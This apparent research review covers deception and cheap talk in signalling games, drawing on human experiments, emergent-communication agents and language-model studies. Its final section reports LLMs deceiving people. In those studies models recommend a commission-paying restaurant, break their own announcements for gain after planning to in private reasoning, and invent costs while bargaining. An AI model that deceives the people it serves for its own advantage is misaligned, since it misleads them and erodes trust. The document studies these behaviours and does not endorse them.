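Blume, Lai and Lim report a similar result from a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz. Sellers knew the quality of an asset and buyers didn't, and the conflict was severe enough that talk should have made no difference. When sellers could talk, more trades went through, mainly because gullible buyers often bid more than the asset was worth. Overcommunication can also help both sides. In a bargaining experiment by Valley and colleagues, buyer and seller each had private information, and people who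 could talk reached more of the worthwhile deals than any equilibrium allows.

### When interests are opposed

Suppose a sender sees one of two equally likely colours and names one to a receiver. He wins if he guesses the colour she saw, and she wins if he doesn't. If her message carries no information, she names blue equally often whichever colour she saw, so she tells the truth exactly half the time. The receiver must also believe her half the time; otherwise she could gain by always lying or always telling the truth.

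In *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game*, Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz found more honesty than equilibrium predicts in a constant-sum game. When they let receivers pay to punish a sender, the people who punished liars were also the ones who told the truth more often than predicted. This suggests that the extra honesty comes from people who think lying is wrong, whoever does it. However, the chance to punish did not reduce deception overall. In a later experiment by the same researchers, senders could pay to stay silent, and they often did, although silence could not earn them more than a message could.

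*Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) found a different result when senders talked about their intentions. Students in Hong Kong played matching pennies, in which each player chose H or T. If the choices matched, the sender won 40 points and the receiver won 20. If they differed, the payoffs were reversed. Before choosing, the sender announced a move.

Senders kept their word 59 percent of the time, but this is little evidence of excess honesty, because they favoured H in both their announcements and their play, which alone would have produced a match about 57 percent of the time. They played H 75 percent of the time after announcing it and 73 percent after announcing T. Receivers acted as if they believed the announcement in about 47 percent of cases and averaged 30.6 points, not significantly different from the 30 predicted in equilibrium.

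The announcements were therefore as uninformative as the theory predicts, but not because the players reasoned as it assumes. Before choosing, senders had to say how they expected receivers to respond. They expected the receiver to believe them in 64 percent of cases, to assume they were lying in 30 percent, and to ignore the announcement in only 6 percent. Lafky and colleagues liken this to Crawford's model, in which the behaviour of different kinds of players can cancel out.

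### A dislike of lying

Many people seem to dislike lying. In a 2005 experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy, senders could profit by misleading a receiver about which of two options paid the receiver more. They lied more when a lie would earn them more and less when it would cost the receiver more. But concern for the receiver can't fully explain their reluctance to lie. Lafky and colleagues note that people in Gneezy's experiment also avoided taking a gain if it required a lie, even when the payoffs to both sides were the same as in a choice that required no lie.

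Lafky and colleagues tested for the same reluctance to lie in a setting where lying harmed nobody. Students saw the results of two computerised dice and were asked to report the lower one. They earned 10 points for each unit they reported, whether or not the report was true, so someone who cared only about money would always have reported a six. Of the students, 58 percent falsely reported a six, 14 percent told a smaller lie, and 28 percent told the truth.

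The students also played a game designed to test whether this reluctance explains overcommunication. The sender learned a colour, blue or green, and the receiver chose X, Y or Z. The sender's payoffs are listed first.

| Receiver's choice | Colour is blue | Colour is green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| Y | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Z | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

The sender could say "blue", "green" or "either". In equilibrium the receiver learns nothing and always chooses Z, for 50 points. Receivers actually averaged 57.6. When the colour was blue, senders said "blue" 93 percent of the time. When it was green, they said "green" only 4 percent of the time, "blue" 43 percent and "either" 53 percent. "Either" was true, but it strongly suggested that the colour was green, because it was green in 92 percent of the cases where senders said "either".

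Students made these decisions in pairs, and each partner first wrote down what they expected the other side to do and why. This let Lafky and colleagues compare each message with the sender's beliefs. Given those beliefs, 85 percent of messages were the most profitable available, although only 7 percent of the beliefs matched the equilibrium. Assistants who read the reasons found a concern with payoffs in 95 percent of them and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in 6 percent. Senders were no more honest in rounds they knew would count towards the receiver's pay, which suggests that kindness had little influence on their messages.

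The dice task only partly predicted behaviour in this game. Students who had reported their dice honestly avoided a false statement about the colour 89 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the others. But they weren't significantly more likely to name the true colour, or to keep their word in matching pennies. They seem to have disliked saying something false, but didn't seem to feel obliged to tell the whole truth.

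This is the most direct comparison of the two explanations. It favours strategic reasoning but probably understates the dislike of lying. A sender with a green colour who expected the receiver to take her literally would earn 50 by saying "either" and only 30 by saying "blue", so the honest message was also the more profitable one. Students advising a partner may also have felt they should talk about points. When other students played alone, 17 percent of their messages were "green", compared with 4 percent in pairs, although some of the "green" messages may have been mistakes.

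Blume, Lai and Lim also describe an experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters in which people often lied when they could make only precise statements. When they could also make vague statements, they used those instead. Listeners could have inferred the facts from the vague statements, but they failed to.

### Limited steps of reasoning

Crawford's Mortals offer another explanation, since people who reason only a few steps ahead remain somewhat honest and trusting. Cai and Wang looked for such people in a session where 32 volunteers played 31 rounds at a bias of 4. They assigned a rule to anyone who followed it at least 60 percent of the time. The table also shows what a person following each rule would have earned on average against the people on the other side.

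| Sender's rule | Senders | Points | Receiver's rule | Receivers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 2 | 23 | Believe the message | 3 | 58 |
| Add the bias | 8 | 46 | Expect senders to add the bias | 3 | 72 |
| Always say 9 | 10 | 49 | Always choose 5 | 11 | 72 |
| Best reply to actual receivers | 4 | 50 | Best reply to actual senders | 9 | 77 |
| No clear rule | 8 | | No clear rule | 6 | |

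Even senders who add the bias reveal some information. They report a 1 as 5, a 3 as 7, and anything higher as 9, so a receiver who knows this rule can identify a 1 or a 3 and can tell when the number is higher.

A simulation based on these rules matched the overall results well, but only after Cai and Wang assumed that the unclassified players were honest or trusting half the time and chose at random the other half. A rival model, in which players have accurate beliefs about each other but make random mistakes, especially when those mistakes reduce their payoffs only a little, also fitted the main patterns fairly well. So the fit alone doesn't establish that people reason in steps. It also doesn't explain why someone tells the truth every time, which could come from naivety or from principle.

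Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked senders' eyes to study their reasoning more directly. Senders looked too much at the payoffs for the true state, which fits the idea that they start from the truth. Their pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies. This could reflect guilt or mental effort, so it is compatible with both explanations.

A betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues, which Crawford also describes, separates them more clearly because the players don't communicate. Two players each choose to bet or pass. If both bet, their payoffs depend on which of three equally likely states has occurred. Otherwise, each gets 10.

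| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. Player 2 will pass if the state is A. If player 1 learns that the state is not C, he should realise that a bet can go ahead only in B, where he would get only 5, so he should pass too. If player 2 learns that the state is not A, she should then realise that a bet can go ahead only in C, where she would get only 5, so she should also pass. No bet should ever take place, yet about half of the participants chose to bet. A failure to ask why the other person is willing to bet can explain this, unlike a dislike of lying.

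Honesty and limited reasoning probably both explain some of the behaviour. Blume, Lai and Lim report that when Wood estimated the two together, each could explain part of it, but limited reasoning was more important. Cai and Wang found little support for a simpler explanation, that people defer to experts, because the results hardly changed when senders' own information was sometimes wrong and receivers knew it.

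### Does practice help?

Overcommunication did not fade as people played in Cai and Wang's 31-round session, which suggests that it did not come from inexperience. The correlation between state and message was 0.24 in the first five rounds and 0.34 in the last six, and receivers' average earnings fell from 68 to 62 points, though the change was not statistically significant. But these players met a new partner each time and saw only the results of their own rounds.

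Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle gave participants more to learn from, with 60 rounds against the same six opponents and a summary of what all the senders had done. Over time, senders revealed less and receivers became less gullible. Even so, receivers kept some trust that no equilibrium allows. In one game, senders of one type still got the action they wanted every time in the last five rounds, because the senders who had a reason to imitate them only sometimes did.

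Competition may speed up the change. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders with private biases advise one receiver, and exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had volunteers in Taiwan play both the five-state game of Wang, Spezio and Camerer and a three-state version. The volunteers overcommunicated in the original but played closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. So part of the overcommunication seems to come from difficulty and inexperience, and that part fades only if people get clear and repeated evidence of how others behave.

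### Agents that talk to people

Equilibrium is the wrong benchmark for any agent that talks to people or learns from what they write, because people who know that a speaker is biased still tend to believe too much. Against Cai and Wang's receivers, a sender who told the truth earned 23 points, while one who simply added the bias to the truth earned 46. An agent that learned only from its score would therefore have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and it could discover this without reasoning about equilibrium.

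An agent that has learned from human language may at first communicate more as people do than as the theory predicts. It would have learned from speakers who exaggerate but still convey some information, and it may also have picked up their reluctance to state what they know is false. The experiments suggest that this reluctance is a weak safeguard against deception. It varies with the person and the stakes, and many people who won't lie will say something true but vague instead.

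## What do agents that learn to communicate from scratch do?

In studies of emergent communication, researchers give two learning agents a channel for sending symbols that have no meaning at first, reward each agent for its own results, and see whether the symbols come to mean anything. Unlike language models, these agents haven't learned honesty or trust from human language, so their behavior comes from the payoffs and the learning method.

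Equilibrium theory alone can't predict what learning agents will do. It identifies states that players would not leave once there, but as Huttegger and Zollman point out, the usual search for equilibria doesn't model how a population reaches them. Even players who want the same thing may not arrive at a shared code.

*Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) describes the simplest case. A sender has an urn for each of two states and draws a ball to choose which of two signals to send. The receiver has an urn for each signal and draws a ball to choose which state to guess. If he guesses right, each of them adds another ball of the kind they drew. When the states are equally likely, this rule leads to a perfect code with probability one. But in an evolutionary version where one state is likelier, some populations end up with receivers who always guess that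 state. With three or more states, some populations get stuck with a code that only partly distinguishes the states.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey linking game theory with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argues that game theory's results on communication settle questions that practitioners otherwise answer by experiment. The experiments suggest that, when agents' interests conflict, equilibrium results settle less than the survey claims.

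### A game on a circle

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, built a game in which they could set the conflict of interest exactly. The sender and the receiver each have a target on a circle, and the receiver's is always *b* degrees further round than the sender's. The sender sees her own target and sends one symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point on the circle. Each player's loss is the angle between that point and their own target.

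The players want the same thing when *b* is 0, and the game is constant-sum when *b* is 180, because the targets are then on opposite sides and every degree closer to one is a degree further from the other. If the symbols carry no information, each player loses 90 degrees on average. If the receiver learns everything, he can hit his own target, so he loses nothing and the sender loses *b* degrees.

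Both players were small neural networks that trained together for 480,000 games. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested seven biases from 0 to 180 degrees, tried 100 combinations of training settings at each, and reported the best. The networks passed on useful information when the conflict was moderate. At 120 degrees and above, the information became erratic and negligible. At 180, the receiver got no information from the symbols after some early instability. Because the results come from the best of 100 combinations, they show what such learners can achieve, which may be more than they usually do.

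The players' combined loss rose steadily with the bias. That rise alone is weak evidence that less information got through, because the combined loss can never be less than *b* and would have risen even with perfect information. Better evidence is how far the loss fell below 180 degrees, the combined loss from uninformed guessing. At a bias of 120 degrees, the networks could have reduced the loss by up to 60 degrees, but they barely reduced it.

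Noukhovitch and colleagues take the cutoff at 120 degrees as support for Crawford and Sobel's result that talk fails beyond a certain bias. But that result doesn't carry over to a circle. In Crawford and Sobel's equilibria, each interval must be wider than the one before it by four times the bias. On a line, the widths can grow until the scale ends, but on a circle the last interval borders the first, so the first would have to be wider than itself. So if the receiver gives one fixed answer to each symbol, as this one did, there is no informative equilibrium at any bias above zero. The networks were communicating outside equilibrium, which fits the finding that they generally didn't settle on one code.

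### Codes that keep changing

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) finds the same thing in a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with a finite number of states. It replaces the sender with a simple learning algorithm that estimates the sender's payoff from each message in each state. The algorithm usually sends the message with the highest estimate but occasionally experiments. The receiver always knows the algorithm's current strategy and chooses its best response to each message.

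When the two sides had the same interests, every simulation with 21 states reached at least 98 percent of the benefit of full honesty, even if the algorithm started out babbling. Babbling didn't last because any message that was slightly more common in one state moved the receiver's action towards that state. Sending the message in that state then brought a higher reward, so the algorithm did it more often.

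No simulation reached 100 percent, because the algorithm's experiments made every message slightly unreliable. The receiver hedged by choosing actions closer to the middle of the scale, and the sender learned to exaggerate to compensate, even though the two sides wanted exactly the same thing.

When the sender had a bias, no outcome was stable, not even Crawford and Sobel's intervals. In the simulations, the sender used one message for every state above some threshold. Below the threshold, its messages came close to revealing the state, but their meanings kept changing because in each state the sender could gain by sending the message for the next state up. The receiver kept up with every change, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium.

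These players communicated more than equilibrium predicts, as people do in the laboratory, but for a different reason, since the algorithm had no dislike of lying and the receiver was never gullible. The result might depend on the receiver adapting instantly, but Calvano and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides had to learn and the sender still passed on substantial information.

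A small population can also stay honest when honesty is not an equilibrium. In an example from Huttegger and colleagues, the sender always wants the receiver to choose "high", while the receiver wants to match a state that is high 40 percent of the time. In equilibrium the receiver ignores the signal and chooses "low", so the sender's average payoff is 0.48 and the receiver's is 0.6. Honest signals would raise these payoffs to 0.88 and 1, but a sender could then get 1 by always signalling "high".

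If successful strategies spread by imitation and new ones seldom appear, a small population spends 57 percent of its time signalling perfectly and only 19 percent in equilibrium. Switching from useless signals to honest ones raises the sender's payoff by 0.40, while switching from honesty to exploitation raises it by only 0.12, so exploitation takes over more slowly. Larger populations spend less of their time signalling honestly.

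### Does a leak between opponents make lying pay?

The philosopher Elliott Wagner showed in 2012 that signals can keep carrying some information even in a zero-sum signalling game. As Huttegger and colleagues summarise the result, the game has no informative equilibrium, but the populations of senders and receivers never settle into any equilibrium, and their signals carry some information while the populations keep changing.

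The earlier guessing game with two colours, in which the sender wins if the receiver guesses wrong, shows how. Suppose every sender is either honest or a liar, and every receiver either believes messages or inverts them. As in Martínez and Godfrey-Smith's simulations, a type spreads when it does better than its population's average. If 80 percent of senders are honest at first and half the receivers are believers, the populations pass through these four points again and again:

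| Honest senders | Believing receivers | Share of rounds senders win |
|---|---|---|
| 72% | 72% | 40% |
| 28% | 72% | 60% |
| 28% | 28% | 40% |
| 72% | 28% | 60% |

When senders are honest, receivers who believe them do well, so believers multiply. Liars then do well against the believers, which gives an advantage to receivers who invert the message. Once inverters spread, honest senders do better again. At the second point a liar wins 72 percent of her rounds, but at the third she wins only 28 percent. Over a full cycle, liars and honest senders both win exactly half. Wagner's own game has more strategies, and its populations change chaotically instead of in a regular cycle.

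This behaviour is common among learners. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that a broad family of learning rules never converges in two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium that uses every strategy. The growth rule in the example is replicator dynamics, and *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games and its invariant measures* (2023) notes that its averages over time still approach equilibrium.

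So Wagner's result doesn't show that lying is a way to beat an opponent. Lies help the sender for a while because receivers haven't adjusted to them, but honesty helps at other times for the same reason, and the gains cancel. The leak also disappeared when Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added random mutation to their simulations, and it didn't last in the circular game at 180 degrees.

A player who adapts faster than the rest can still profit. In the example, a receiver who always knew the current share of honest senders could win up to 80 percent of his rounds. Either side can gain this advantage, but it disappears if the other side learns just as quickly.

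### Communication and manipulation

In some of Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, one player did do much worse than the other. The sender transmitted a number instead of a symbol, drawing it from a bell curve whose centre and width she learned. The players' combined loss was lower than with symbols, which by the usual measure meant better communication. But at biases of 120 and 150 degrees, the receiver hit his own target almost every time, while the sender's loss was usually close to the full bias. She had not learned to protect herself, since sending the same number every time would have reduced her loss to 90 degrees.

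Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore distinguish communication, which benefits both sides, from manipulation, in which one side dominates the other. The manipulator can be the sender or the receiver. In these runs it was the receiver, and neither agent deceived the other. The receiver learned the truth from a sender that would have done better to hide it.

The total loss can't be used to tell the two cases apart, because at a bias of 120, losses of 60 and 60 have the same sum as losses of 120 and 0. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest adding the squared losses instead, which gives 7,200 for the even split and 14,400 for the uneven one. They offer this only as a rule of thumb for choosing training settings and advise checking that each side gains.

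The receiver's advantage came mostly from the training method. When the sender learned the logarithm of the curve's variance instead of the variance itself, the losses became much more even and performance at 120 and 150 degrees improved considerably. The point where communication fails therefore depends on how the agents learn and what kind of message they can send, as well as on their conflict of interest.

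### Negotiators who kept quiet

Asking who benefits also changed the interpretation of an earlier failure. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew only its own values for the items. They took turns proposing a division, and either could accept the other's last proposal. If they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

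In some versions the agents could see each other's proposals. In others the proposals were hidden, and the agents could exchange only non-binding strings of arbitrary symbols. Selfish agents divided the items fairly when they could see proposals, but symbols alone didn't help them. They earned 75 percent of the best possible joint reward with symbols alone, compared with 77 percent when they couldn't communicate, and their messages consisted mostly of a single symbol.

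Agents that received the sum of both rewards did learn to use the symbols, and reached 99 percent, compared with 95 percent without communication. Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. They suspected that selfish agents also failed because they couldn't remember earlier games, so they couldn't punish a false message.

Noukhovitch and colleagues reran the selfish version and found a simpler explanation. The agent that moved first dominated when neither could see the other's proposals, and adding symbols changed nothing. To test whether the code was just too hard to learn, they let each agent choose which parts of its proposal to reveal. The second agent tried to communicate, but the first had learned to hide everything because it did better when neither side knew the other's proposals.

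The researchers then changed the rules so that a deal required one agent to repeat the other's last proposal. Both agents now did badly without communication. When they were given symbols, they learned to use them and both did better, but they still collected only a small part of the available reward.

This shows that selfish agents can develop cheap talk in a single negotiation if both benefit from it. It may not fully explain the original failure, because Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce what Cao and colleagues had seen, even with their help. In the original experiment, agents that could communicate only through symbols took turns claiming everything.

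### One liar among cooperators

A symbol must have an accepted meaning before anyone can lie with it, and symbols in a code that keeps changing may never acquire one. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a team of cooperating agents to share what they saw. They then replaced one member with an agent trained to maximize only its own reward, and kept the others fixed while it learned.

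In two of the tasks, six agents explored a grid and earned rewards for entering squares that no agent had visited. In the third, 16 agents had to reach separate destinations without colliding. The table shows the selfish agent's average score.

| Task | Unable to send messages | Able to send messages | After the team retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the whole grid | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Explore one side of the grid | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
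| Reach a destination | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to translate the messages back into observations. Its translations showed that the cooperators reported truthfully and the selfish agent sent false reports. On the whole grid, the average cooperator scored 58.6 alongside a selfish agent that couldn't send messages, but only 45.6 alongside one that could. Nobody had instructed the selfish agent to lie or rewarded it for harming the others. When the agents didn't compete for anything, being able to send messages made no difference.

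The fixed cooperators resembled Crawford's Believers because they kept trusting a code after the reason to trust it was gone. Once they could learn again, their average on the whole grid recovered to 60.8, and in every task the selfish agent did worse than when it couldn't send messages.

Two features of the training limit what we can conclude from this. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained one side at a time, so the selfish agent could not adapt to the team's new defences. The training method also let the selfish agent calculate how changes in its messages would alter the others' actions. Noukhovitch and colleagues ruled out a similar method in their own game because it would have given the sender an unfair advantage. Without this ability, the selfish agent might have found profitable lies more slowly or missed them.

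### Robots that hid food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) ran an older test with many competitors in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests*, simulating the evolution of robots that gave off light while foraging. At first the light was brightest near food, which helped other robots find it. The robots were competing for the food, so they quickly evolved to conceal its location. In Sobel's terms, a robot that goes dark at the food deceives the others without lying, because its light would have brought their beliefs closer to the truth.

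The robots never completely stopped revealing where the food was. According to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, after about 500 generations, about 60 percent never lit up near food, but about 10 percent still did most of the time. A third of the robots were strongly drawn to the light, and another third avoided it.

Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became less informative, robots gained less by hiding it, until selection was too weak to remove the mutants that still lit up. The robots' signals therefore settled at a low but stable level of information, unlike in Wagner's game, where signals carry some information because the populations never settle.

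Robots could also evolve honest signals. In earlier experiments, *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) varied how closely related the robots in a colony were and whether selection acted on individuals or whole colonies. Mitri (2015) reports that signals became reliable when robots were closely related or when selection favoured successful colonies. Unrelated robots selected as individuals evolved to suppress cues that revealed where food was. Cao and colleagues' negotiators likewise developed useful signals when they had a stake in each other's success.

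## What do language models do when a game gives them reason to lie?

A language model can lie in its first message because, unlike agents that learn to signal from scratch, it starts with words that already have accepted meanings. In the studies below, researchers described a game to a model in a prompt and recorded what it said and did, without training it to play.

### Advisers with something to gain

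Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight models in Sally's position in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw a number from 0 to 1 and a bias between 0 and 0.12, then sent one message. The models ranged from GPT-4o to newer reasoning models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The models reported the number exactly when there was no bias, and usually reported the number plus the bias when there was one. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Eight of the 32 human senders in Cai and Wang's long session followed the same rule.

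These reports are lies if taken literally, but a receiver who knows the habit can subtract the bias and recover the truth. The study's receiver could do this because it was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages. On a scale from 0 for useless messages to 1 for complete information, the models scored 0.96 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.82 at a bias of 0.12. The most informative equilibria at those biases score only 0.53 and 0.18.

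Both sides therefore did better than they would in any equilibrium. At a bias of 0.12, the sender's typical loss was 0.016, compared with 0.050 in the best equilibrium. In theory, this arrangement should break down as senders exaggerate more and more, but the models didn't try to gain by doing so.

Some language models could have played the equilibrium. When the prompt stated how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, while the other models almost never did. Without that hint, even the reasoning models only added the bias.

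Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, gave the adviser a commission instead of a numerical bias. One model played Maya, a restaurant consultant, and another played Alex, a tourist who wanted authentic local food. Maya knew that the restaurant Luau suited him better, but its rival Coco paid her 20 percent for each guest. Pham counted a recommendation of Coco as deception. When Alex trusted Maya fully and both remembered earlier consultations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended Coco in 85 percent of trials without being told to deceive. Three of the four models tested did so in most trials.

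### Promises the models did not make

A player can mislead others about her plans as well as about facts. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six one-shot, mixed-motive games for three to five players. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice. They wrote the announcements themselves so that every model faced the same situations, and they counted any departure from a model's announcement as a lie.

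The models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 29 percent for Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

Many of these departures hurt nobody. In one game, three fishers share a lake, and all get nothing if they catch more than nine fish between them. Suppose a model has announced a catch of 2 and the others have announced 4 each. If everyone catches what they announced, the total is 10 and they all get nothing, but if the model catches only 1, everyone keeps their fish. The study calls this a win-win lie. A selfish lie benefits the model at the group's expense. The models took 72.9 percent of their chances to tell win-win lies and 38.4 percent of their chances to tell selfish ones.

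That gap suggests some concern for the other players, but it depends on what the researchers counted as a chance to lie. In a game called Weakest Link, each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own effort. Suppose a model has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest effort among the others is 3. Keeping its word would earn it −1. Dropping to 2 would earn it 2 and hurt the group, so the researchers counted this as a chance for a selfish lie. But dropping to 3 would earn it 3 and hurt nobody, so even a completely selfish player would pass up the selfish lie.

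Two of the games avoid this problem because a player can gain from breaking a promise only at the others' expense. In one, diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. In the other, players contribute to a common fund that grows by half before they share it equally. A calculation from the detailed results for groups of three shows that in these games the models took about two thirds of their chances to break a promise for gain. Harm to others restrained only some of the models. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B took every chance, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about two thirds in the dinner game and half in the fund game.

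Shi and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 to check the explanations the models gave for 20,428 broken promises. About half of the explanations did not mention the announcement, and the share ranged from 19 percent for Qwen3-235B to 83 percent for GPT-5-mini. They conclude that most promise-breaking looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoffs than deliberate deception. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, and a model had little cause to discuss a promise somebody else had written for it.

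### Are the lies planned?

Many of the same researchers then let models write their own announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then made their announcements in turn and chose their actions after hearing everyone else's. Afterwards they saw the results and rated how much they trusted one another.

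The table shows how often agents acted against their announcements when all five ran on the same model. The figures in brackets show the share of those cases in which the agent's private plan had already differed from its announcement.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bill | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| Bar that is fun only if under half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
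| Shared lake | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| Someone must volunteer | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Common fund | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Across all the games and models, agents' plans indicated beforehand that they would break about four fifths of the announcements they went on to break. The rest may not have been lies. For example, an agent that sincerely announces it will go to the bar, then hears two others announce the same, has good reason to stay at home.

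The plans are the models' own accounts and may not reflect how they reached their decisions. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked for the decision in the reasoning a model writes before answering. They gave four small open models tasks such as bluffing at cards and selling a used car with hidden defects. They cut the reasoning off after a given sentence, had the model complete it 50 times, and counted the deceptive endings.

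In 16 to 58 percent of deceptive runs, depending on the model, a single sentence in the model's reasoning raised the share of deceptive endings by more than 30 percentage points. On average, that sentence came about three fifths of the way through. At least some of the deception therefore followed from an identifiable step before the model answered.

### Do they persist?

Some of the agents in the repeated games became more truthful, but that did not always make them more cooperative. In the first round of the shared-bill game, all the Claude agents announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones. In the second round only 6 percent of their announcements were false, and the rate then stayed between 12 and 28 percent. They had mostly stopped hiding their orders, but their average payoff stayed close to 2, which is what each diner gets when everyone orders the expensive dish.

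In the common fund game, almost all announcements by GPT-5.2 and Claude were false at first, but fewer than one in ten were by the end. GPT-5.2's payoff settled near 5, the payoff when nobody contributes. Claude's rose from 5 to 6.07, so its agents had begun to contribute as well as tell the truth.

Other agents changed little or became less reliable. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 percent of its announcements about dinner in every round. In the volunteering game, it broke 10 percent of its announcements in the first round and 33 percent in the last.

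In the dinner game, Llama agents regularly said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which gave each of them a payoff of 3 instead of 2. They were the most cooperative group, even though they were the least honest by the study's measure.

### Who profits?

Payoffs diverged when the researchers mixed models. In the dinner game, a lone Llama agent that spoke first among four Claude agents averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. A lone Claude agent that spoke first among four Llama agents averaged 5.99, about 4 more than the Llama agents. Groups that mixed only Claude and GPT-5.2 had almost no gap in payoffs, because both models ordered the expensive dish.

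Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the models treat announcements. Llama seemed to take "I'll order the cheap dish" as a commitment and respond in kind, while Claude and GPT-5.2 treated it as cheap talk. The gap appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten.

Llama's trust cannot be the whole explanation, because in its own groups Llama ordered the cheap dish even after hearing the others announce the expensive one. The lone Claude agent also hardly needed to lie. When it spoke last instead of first, it broke only 15 percent of its announcements instead of 55 percent, but it still averaged 5.54. A diner who orders the expensive dish gains 3.8 whether or not she has announced it, and a false promise earns her more only if it persuades someone else to order the cheap one. The payoffs therefore show that Claude exploited Llama's generosity, but not how much its lies added.

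The result also varied with the mix of models in the group. In a group of two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, the study reports that Llama was ahead by 2.85. Outside the shared-bill game, most gaps were smaller, although a lone Claude agent also did much better than Llama agents in the bar game.

### Bargaining with private information

In a negotiation, both sides gain from a deal but have opposite interests over the price. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain with copies of themselves over groceries such as rice and soap. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer a maximum, and these limits always left room for a deal. In each of up to six rounds, both sides simultaneously sent a message and a price. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

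Each model played 80 trials in each of four conditions. In two of the conditions, one side knew both limits, while the other knew its own limit and only a range for its opponent's. GPT-5.2 then rated the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant an outright lie, 1 meant a misleading but technically true statement, 2 meant withholding unhelpful facts without misleading anyone, and 4 meant giving help that went against its own interest.

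| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of the gain | Uninformed seller's share of the gain | Informed seller's honesty | Informed buyer's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

The informed agents misled their opponents but still got the smaller share. Their opponents were slightly too trusting, with average credulity scores of 2.3 to 2.7 on a scale where 2 meant judging claims critically. When both sides knew both limits, they split the gain almost evenly, so knowing more than their opponents seems to have hurt the informed agents.

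Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side made concessions towards it. Bargaining theory predicts the opposite, but one source of the informed side's advantage in that theory is the ability to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In this game both sides named prices at once, which may explain part of the mismatch.

Outright lies were rare, much as false statements were far less common than vague talk in the Among Us games. One exception came from a trial in which neither side knew the other's limit. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could accept $1.32 for a loaf of bread told the buyer $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time". It later claimed it could not go below $2.30, and the buyer paid that. The seller took about three quarters of the gain from the trade, so this lie may well have increased its profit.

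The study's comparison of honesty with profit can't show whether lying is profitable in general. Each model bargained only with itself, and the researchers averaged its profits as buyer and seller. Whenever the two sides reach a deal, their shares add up to the whole gain, so the average is close to half the gain no matter how much either side lies.

### Conflict, gain and wording

Greater conflict does not reliably produce more frequent lies in these studies. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the models exaggerated by more as the bias grew, but most of their reports were already false at the smallest bias. In the repeated games, the three models broke their announcements least often in Weakest Link, where everyone does best if all make full effort, with an average of 13 percent. But the average was 74 percent in the shared bill and 44 percent in the common fund, even though those two games pose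 much the same conflict, since in both a player gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do.

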